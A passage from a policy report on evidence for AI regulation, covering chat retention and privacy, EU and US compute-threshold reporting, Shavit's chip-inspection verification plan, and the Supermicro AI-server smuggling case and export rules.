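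None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation, and none of the six in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. DW reported that in July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Claude, China's Ministry of Commerce had said the charges lacked a factual basis and applied double standards, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that in private talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

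The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This would penalise a customer without proof of a breach. Toner warned that measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate users too, and a wrongly suspected user would receive worse answers without knowing why.

### The case for deleting chats

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, so a large store of chats is an attractive target for thieves. Deleting chats prevents them from being stolen later. Toner's testimony mentions an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and hackers who took four terabytes of data in 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data. Those thefts were of business secrets and training material, but they show that AI companies and their suppliers can lose data.

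Long retention may also discourage people from asking questions. Someone with violent thoughts may be less willing to discuss them with a chatbot that could report the user to the police, in which case there would be no record and no conversation that might help. The number of people who would react this way is unknown and probably depends more on well-publicised referrals than on the wording of a privacy policy.

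The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose in using the data requires. A legal duty to keep the data can justify longer storage, but the duty has to come from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American judge's order isn't enough by itself. A European legislature could pass a retention rule for AI companies, but it would have to show that the rule was necessary and proportionate. A requirement to keep every chat for five years would be hard to defend on those grounds.

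Police access makes retention riskier for users even if nobody steals the records. In the United States, the police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of private messages from an online service, but a warrant can cover anything the company still has. A chat that someone wrote at 17 and forgot could turn up in an unrelated case ten years later.

### Keeping less without losing the proof

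The *New York Times* case used three ways of limiting the intrusion, and each loses different evidence.

| Approach | Example | Evidence it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted retention | After September 2025, OpenAI kept saving outputs only from agreed accounts | Anything outside the chosen accounts, and anything deleted before someone chose them |
| De-identification | OpenAI removed identifying details from 20 million chats | Who wrote a chat, and whether several chats came from the same person or company |
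| Court-supervised access | A protective order restricts what the parties may do with the chats | Anything erased before the court acts, and any warning that has to arrive quickly |

De-identified samples work well for measuring how often something happens. If one chat in 100,000 reproduces a news article, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples. But such a sample is nearly useless for proving a particular act. If the sample were drawn from 20 billion chats, any given conversation would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, and even then an investigator couldn't tell whose it was. Distillation cases depend on payment details and addresses, which de-identification removes.

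Anonymizing chats also protects privacy less than it seems to. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can trace much supposedly anonymous data back to individuals with a little work. A chat that mentions a rare disease, a small town and an employer may identify its writer even without a name. The main safeguard is then the protective order, which works only if every lawyer and expert in the case obeys it.

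Court supervision suits lawsuits, which can wait for a judge, but it would be too slow for an imminent attack. Emergency disclosure to the police therefore needs its own rule, including a record that a court can review afterwards.

Targeted retention seems the best starting point for a general law. A provider could keep flagged chats and the decisions about them for two or three years and delete most others after 30 days. It could keep account and payment data somewhat longer, because those records reveal less about a person's life and link one account to another. The weakness of targeted retention is that nobody would learn what the filters had missed. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged chats, de-identified and available only under court supervision, would help reveal those misses. If a provider handled a billion chats a year, flagged 1% of them and sampled one in a thousand of the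 rest, it would keep about 11 million chats, or 1.1%.

Customers with zero-retention agreements would need a separate rule, because the provider keeps no chats to flag or sample later. The law could let them keep those agreements for ordinary work but require them to keep their own logs for high-risk uses, as the EU's AI Act will require of companies that use high-risk systems. The party with the most to hide would then hold the evidence, so the logs should be tamper-evident.

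## Reporting and checking the computing power used in training

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The developer counts the operations itself, and a company that stays just below the threshold usually files nothing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that filed nothing miscounted, lied or never trained a large model. To prove a breach, an investigator may have to work out a training run's operation count long after the run finished.

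### The legal thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, very capable general-purpose models. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

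The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. After its first report, a company would have had to confirm each quarter in which it had no such run, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row. This would have prevented null compliance for nearly two years, but only among companies that had already reported once. The department estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total.

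President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say they should estimate the total before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The notice must give the number of operations to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

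A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for the computing power used to train it, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company. The duties then apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that hid a training run would probably have broken several other rules in the meantime.

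California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The dates in the table come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and DLA Piper (2026).

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Repealed in January 2025 |
| US proposal for quarterly reports, September 2024 | 10^26 | Never took effect |
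| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

Of the rules in force, only the EU's requires developers to report their training compute to an authority. Illinois's law may provide a better check on compute than California's because it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor who must decide whether a developer complied has a reason to ask how it counted its compute.

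### Estimating the compute of a run

The number of operations needed to train a language model is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to process it, then about four more operations per weight to work out how the weight should change. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20% above the threshold in the state laws and 12 times the EU's.

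The formula assumes that the model uses every weight to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. If the same model used 50 billion weights per token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but far below the American one.

The Commission's guidelines also allow developers to calculate the number of operations from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed it achieved. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second that runs at 40% of its peak does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. About 29,000 such chips would take 100 days to do this.

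It is hard to run 29,000 chips for 100 days without leaving records. The software that schedules the jobs logs the hours. If the developer rents the chips at $2 an hour, the cloud company will bill it for about $139 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 41 megawatts, and the electricity company has the meter readings. The developer controls only some of these records, since the cloud and electricity companies keep their own.

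Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^25 operations, but its bills show 69 million chip-hours. If all those hours went to the declared training run, the chips ran at 12% of their peak speed. An investigator would want to know why the company paid for so much unused capacity. The company may have a good explanation, such as having used the same chips for failed experiments or to serve customers. Bills and meter readings set an upper limit on the training compute, and the developer then has to show what else the chips were doing.

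The EU also requires developers just below the 10^25 threshold to keep some of the necessary figures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who offers a general-purpose model must document its architecture, the computing resources used and the energy consumed, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. This exemption is awkward because an open-source developer that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold will also think it doesn't need the documents that would show the mistake. Outsiders can't work out the computing power from the published model alone, because they can count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on.

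SB 53 has no similar documentation duty, and companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

Small breaches would be hard to prove even with good records, because the Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that ends up using 1.04 × 10^25. The developer must keep monitoring the total and document its assumptions, so a company that never updated its estimate would be easier to catch than one that guessed low. A run of 10^26 operations declared as 9 × 10^24 is too far off for the 30% margin to explain.

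### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

An electricity bill can show that chips were busy, but not what they were calculating. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposed a way to find out. A government could use the plan to regulate its own companies, and countries could use it to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The plan assumes that a developer will break the rules only if it expects to still appear compliant.

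A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights, which change after every training step. Under Shavit's plan, each chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip at random moments, copy its portion of the weights into the developer's storage, and save a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot. For the plan's calculations, Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

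The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. It would give inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which would keep the contents secret but prevent the developer from changing them later without being detected. The weight copies would need a lot of storage. If each of 500 billion weights takes 12 bytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, one full copy takes 6 terabytes and a thousand copies take 6 petabytes.

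Inspectors would then choose chips at random and either visit the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript showing how training produced them.

Inspectors test a transcript by re-running parts of the training. They pick two consecutive saved copies of the weights, start from the earlier one, train on the data listed in the transcript, and check whether the result is close to the later copy. An exact match is unlikely because tiny hardware differences add up. The re-run takes place on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust, so the inspectors never see the data. After confirming the transcript, they can use it to count the operations used in training, or to check compliance with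 rules about training data or dangerous abilities.

Checking how much computing power was used in training depends on knowing where the chips are. Shavit suggested a directory to track every specialised AI chip from the factory to its owner and through any resale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so officials could count the chips at the factory, although smuggling would leave gaps in later records.

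Shavit also considered that a developer might lie by reporting one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, every run would have to begin from random weights that a known formula generates from a short starting number. Inspectors could repeat the calculation to check whether the declared starting weights were untrained.

The rules could also require the developer to log a hash of its data and settings before training begins. The developer could not then invent a false history that leads to a particular snapshot, because the snapshot would not exist when it logged the hash. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can list the data from those attempts in advance. Developers rely on reinforcement learning much more now than in 2023, so this gap has grown.

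### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share f of a company's chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors check n chips at random. Each chip they check has a probability of 1 − f of holding no evidence, so they find evidence on at least one chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the chips hold evidence, inspectors have a 63% chance of finding it by checking 100 chips and a 95% chance by checking 300.

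The size of the company affects the number of checks needed only by changing f, the share of its chips that hold evidence of the run. A run on 29,000 chips uses 2.9% of a fleet of one million, and if all of those chips hold evidence, about 100 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In a fleet of ten million, the share is 0.29%, and inspectors need about 1,000 checks for the same chance.

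Some chips that took part will hold nothing useful, because a snapshot from before the run crossed the threshold doesn't show a breach. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit, so that everything in the second half is incriminating. His own formula is longer than the one above because it also includes how often chips take snapshots and how quickly inspectors want to catch the run. It gives these numbers of inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

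| Compute limit, in operations | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (about GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the 60 inspections needed at the American threshold would take one inspector about three weeks. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, would be enough to police runs of about 10^25 operations worldwide. Policing runs the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would be infeasible.

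The formula assumes that the inspectors choose the chips and that the directory is complete. If a company did the whole run on chips that the directory doesn't list, f is zero and no number of checks will find anything.

### Which parts exist

Shavit presented a design with open problems, and most of it is still unbuilt.

| Part of the plan | State of development |
|---|---|
| Chips that run only approved built-in software | Partly available. Nvidia once used such software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips. |
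| Random snapshots of the weights | Not in use. In June 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put them one to five years away. |
| Signed and hashed training records | Working prototypes for small models |
| Re-running parts of a transcript | Possible, but researchers have found ways to fool early versions |
| Directory of chip owners | Proposed. Export records cover part of the trade. |

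Checking transcripts is technically the weakest part. Shavit wanted a method that would catch a developer willing to spend more on forging a transcript than on the training itself, and admitted that nobody had one. He thought inspectors might still deter cheating by keeping some of their tests secret, since the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will run.

By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without all the security features the plan needs. The chips' software also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. A developer breaking the rules would prefer to train on the exempt chips. Even if the plan worked, inspections would come after the training, when someone may already have copied the weights.

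### Research since 2025

Some later work tries to make forgery harder by limiting the compute available for it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a developer lists everything its data centres did and shows that the total matches their capacity. The developer can also use this to prove that it did not carry out a training run above a certain size. Suppose its chips could have worked for 100 million hours and it produces verified records for 97 million. At the rate used above, the missing 3 million hours allow at most 4.3 × 10^24 operations. The developer could have used those hours for undisclosed work, but not for a training run of 10^26 operations.

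*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines this accounting with partial re-runs. If all of a developer's compute is accounted for, a forger can use no more of it than the declared job would have used. Inspectors can also check for features that are hard to fake, such as performance that improves along a predictable curve during training and code structured like a training program.

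*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype in which the training platform, instead of the developer, writes and signs a record of the training run. The developer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and gets back the trained model with a list of hashes that anyone can compare with the files. The prototype handles small models that classify images or analyse tables, so its timings are of little use for estimating how long the same process would take with 29,000 chips.

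*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts that a developer could sign and attach to a released language model, including the versions of the data and code, the type of chip, and when the training run started and ended. The signature ties each claim to a particular file, but the claim can still be false. The list also omits the number of chips, which is needed to calculate the compute from the hardware. The training log would probably show this number, and the list includes the log's hash.

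The cost of verification will decide whether companies accept it. According to Shavit, developers could accept an overhead of 1% of training costs but would resist one of 20%. Re-running 1% of a 10^26-operation training run would take about 690,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Pausing for snapshots and storing transcripts would add to that cost.

If one honestly reported segment in a thousand failed to match because of hardware noise, inspectors who re-ran 300 such segments would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, so they would need to repeat any failed check before accusing anyone. These error rates are invented, and a regulator would need real ones, measured on large models, before a court could rely on a mismatch.

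Inference, which means running a finished model, is harder to check in some ways because inspectors have no training curve to compare with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips could issue signed receipts for inference, to show that a company is running its approved model with the promised safeguards. Compute accounting also needs these receipts, because without them a developer could account for any number of chip-hours by claiming that it was serving customers.

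### How thresholds lose their grip

Even an accurate count of training operations is useful only while it is related to how dangerous a model is, and that relationship changes as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. The law would then no longer cover a model with the same abilities as one it covers today. The European Commission can change its threshold to keep up. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

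Distillation weakens the link further, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* report that New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the final version dropped them. In the EU, a developer has to count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model that generated it. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10^24 operations, and a model with 50 billion parameters trains on them, using another 3 × 10^23. The counted total is less than a quarter of the EU threshold, even if training the larger model took 10^26 operations.

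**Compute spent after pre-training** can also make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning counts towards the total under both EU and Californian rules, but letting a finished model think for longer does not. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who listed extra inference among four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold. (The other three involve building on smaller or existing models.)

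How much this matters is less clear. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls it a big challenge for thresholds, but notes that many techniques stop helping after a point. A GPT-4-level model, for example, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. A company might also use four times as much compute for inference as for training, a ratio that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* mentions, but most of that serves more customers without making any single answer better. Counting all inference compute toward the threshold would therefore catch popular models more than dangerous ones.

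*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models specially trained to benefit from long thinking. That seems more sensible than counting inference, though a regulator would have to define that training, and nearly every new model might qualify.

When a model is developed through several **linked training runs**, it can be unclear which computing operations count toward the total. California counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The list doesn't include generating training data, which the EU counts. It is unclear whether a company that builds on another developer's published model must add that developer's operations to its own, and the company may have no way of knowing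 how many there were.

The EU's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model. If pre-training took 8 × 10^24 operations and the developer adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year after release, the total crosses the threshold and the developer must notify the Commission. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the model would end up with nearly twice its original training compute, and possibly nobody would have to report the additions.

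The treatment of synthetic training data is also odd. A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, but it need not count any of it if the same examples are publicly available. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data is hard to distinguish from other public data. But this means two identical models can have different official totals, and an investigator has to trace where the data came from. The guidelines are not binding, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write any standards for general-purpose models.

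**Training abroad** does not in itself avoid the rules. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it has its headquarters. A developer that trains abroad and doesn't sell in Europe is outside the EU's AI Act. New York's rules apply to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Even when the rules apply, evidence is hard to collect abroad. The AI Office can fine a foreign developer for refusing to answer questions, but it can't send an inspector into a data centre in a country that won't admit one, and a foreign electricity company has no duty to hand over its readings. This is harder still if a developer spreads one run over data centres in several countries, since no single bill or meter would then show a run of 10^26 operations.

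### Compute as a first filter

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of this criticism but argues that compute is still an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one at present. A developer can estimate compute from two numbers before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Beyond Training* similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for spotting models at the training stage but can't govern what happens to them afterwards.

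This defence is convincing if crossing the threshold triggers only a small burden, such as filing a notice. The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours would have come to about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. The defence is less convincing if the threshold alone determines whether the law applies, as it largely does in California, where the law does not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

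A threshold based on capability would match the danger better than one based on compute. The EU also allows for this, since the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Capability is easier to check than compute in one respect, because outsiders can test a released model without entering a data centre. But they can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself, and results depend on how much inference compute and which tools the tester provides. A developer could also plausibly claim not to have known what its model could do, while it would be much harder to deny knowing about a $139 million bill.

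Company size is the easiest to prove, because revenue appears in audited accounts. The $500 million revenue test in the California and New York laws spares small firms the strictest duties, but a start-up with billions from investors and few customers can train as large a model as an established company. New York's original bill instead covered models whose compute cost more than $100 million. It would have covered a run of 10^26 operations at $2 a chip-hour, when the run costs $139 million, but not at $1, when it costs $69 million.

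Compute works best as the trigger for an early notice, with capability tests used to decide which models need stricter rules. Companies below the threshold would otherwise report nothing, so a law could require a yearly form like the one suggested for New York employers. Everyone with enough chips for a very large training run would declare their biggest run, even if it was small, and investigators could check the answer against bills and meter readings.

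The Commerce Department's proposal included a version of this, a duty to report clusters, but set the threshold too high. It covered clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. It would have missed the 29,000 chips that can complete a 10^26 run in 100 days. Lowering the threshold to 10^19, or about 10,000 chips, would cover them, and a company just below it would need more than nine months for such a run. The lower threshold would also require cloud companies and scientific computing centres that have never trained a frontier model to file a declaration every year saying so.

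## Records of who receives advanced AI chips

Inspectors can sample a company's chips for traces of a hidden training run only if they know which chips the company has. The closest thing to a record of this is US export-control paperwork. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to evade that rule, in part by setting out thousands of fake servers to deceive inspectors.

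### Which records can stop a sale

Suppose a US manufacturer sells 200 servers to a data centre in Malaysia. The buyer signs a statement of who will use them and where. The manufacturer, or a freight company acting for it, files an electronic declaration with the government listing the goods, their value and the recipient. The manufacturer also keeps the order, the invoice and the serial numbers. If the sale needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application before the servers leave the country.

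| Record or check | Can it stop the sale? | What it can help to prove later |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Yes, if BIS refuses it | What the exporter told officials about the buyer |
| End-user statement | Only if the exporter or an official doubts it | Who lied about the destination |
| Export declaration | Occasionally, if customs officers hold the shipment | The declared goods, value and recipient |
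| Serial numbers | No | Which buyer received a machine that turns up in China |
| Visit before BIS grants a licence | Yes | What the buyer showed the officials |
| Visit after delivery | No, though it can stop the next sale | Whether the machines were there that day |

US exporters must keep these records for five years, and the period restarts if they learn that somebody has diverted the goods. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. The same maximum applies to bad record-keeping and illegal exports, so destroying the records doesn't lower it. An exporter that makes a $1 million profit on a $10 million sale could be fined $20 million, and even a 5% chance of that fine would cancel the expected profit, though a buyer that exists only on paper has much less to lose.

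Until November 2026, exporters generally needed no licence to send these chips to Malaysia or Singapore unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another restricted country. Some exporters may have overlooked that exception. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese AI companies had bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia after the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader rule in May 2025. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that such sales had needed a licence since 2023. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had but didn't define the term. An exporter accused over a sale made during that year could argue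 that it had misunderstood the law, and ownership records wouldn't show whether it had.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses some chip sales to China, and these leave more detailed records. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, requires an independent laboratory to confirm before export that the chips match the licence application. It also requires a list of remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* adds that the laboratory may test a representative sample of each shipment, and that cloud providers must not let military users reach algorithms trained on the chips. The laboratory test can expose a false description of the chips, but it doesn't track where they go after export.

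### The Supermicro case

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The account below is the prosecutors' and has not been tested at trial.

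The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

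Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. Some news reports mistakenly treat the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

According to prosecutors, the defendants and Company-1's executives used false documents naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders approved inside Supermicro. If exports to Company-1's country needed no licence at the time, Supermicro's compliance staff may have been the only people who had to approve the sales.

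Those staff did check on the servers. The defendants allegedly prepared for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 by putting non-working replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The real servers had already gone to China. When the Commerce Department later planned its own inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it, moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes.

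Prosecutors published surveillance camera pictures of the two men doing this. They also describe encrypted messages in which the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives discussed quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme. The department has not explained what first led investigators to Company-1, or whether the dummies fooled the Commerce Department's inspectors. The inspection may have exposed the scheme. But neither the footage nor the messages came from a record that export law requires. As with Cruise, investigators could check an official account against evidence that the people who gave it had not meant to provide.

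Each defendant faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break export controls, and up to five years on each of two other charges, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including all three conspiracies, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which cites a court filing of 9 October. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had resigned from all his positions the day after his arrest and had pleaded not guilty. He was still denying the charges in October, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the court unsealed the indictment. Sun's plea is good evidence of his own part, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and did.

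Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, a point the company stressed, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. In the prosecutors' account, its compliance team was a target of the deception. Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, Converge Digest reported. Its independent directors then began an investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants, Fortune reported in April 2026. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

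### Matching each machine to its record

Inspectors need to match each machine to its entry in the manufacturer's records, using an identifier that is hard to transfer to another machine. Counting the machines establishes only how many there are. Reading serial numbers is only slightly better, because the stickers can be moved.

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips each contain a secret key that the company installs at the factory. An inspector can switch on a server and send its chips a random number, which they sign with their keys. A replica that doesn't work could not do this. Nvidia's records show which chips the keys belong to, so the inspector can compare those chips with the serial numbers on the original order.

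Testing servers takes longer than counting them, but inspectors can test a sample. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If 10% of those were fakes, an inspector who tested 29 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes each, the tests would take just under ten hours. If all the servers were fakes, one test would be enough. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because a host would choose real ones.

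Data centre owners may object to interruptions, and some customers' jobs run for weeks. Inspectors could allow a few days for a busy server to become free if they seal it first. Even a perfect test shows only that the machine was there that day. Someone could ship it to China the following week, so inspectors would have to return or check it remotely.

### Estimating how many chips are smuggled

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

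The Supermicro case makes the low estimate look doubtful, at least for 2025. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, then $510 million worth of servers contained about 13,000 chips. If prosecutors are right, one group sent more chips to China in about three weeks than the low estimate for all of 2024.

Court cases can't show how many chips are smuggled in total, because they cover only people who got caught, some of whom never obtained the chips. In another 2026 case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand. A directory of chip owners like the one Shavit proposed would allow a better estimate. Officials could subtract the number of chips that owners had accounted for from the number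 that left the factory, though some of the remainder would be broken or lost.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in another country doesn't need to smuggle them, and for years such renting was legal. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

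In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers run the same checks. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian cloud company that owned American chips but had no American partner.

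The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies to the chips instead. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Owners and operators already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

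The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers who rent far too few chips to train a frontier model on those chips alone.

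A low limit makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting an order. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are counted together if they are networked to share work as a unified whole. A customer that wanted 29,000 such chips would need nearly 40 separate sites to keep each below the limit, and could hardly use the chips for one training run without linking the sites. Separate sites would work well enough for running a finished model or generating training data.

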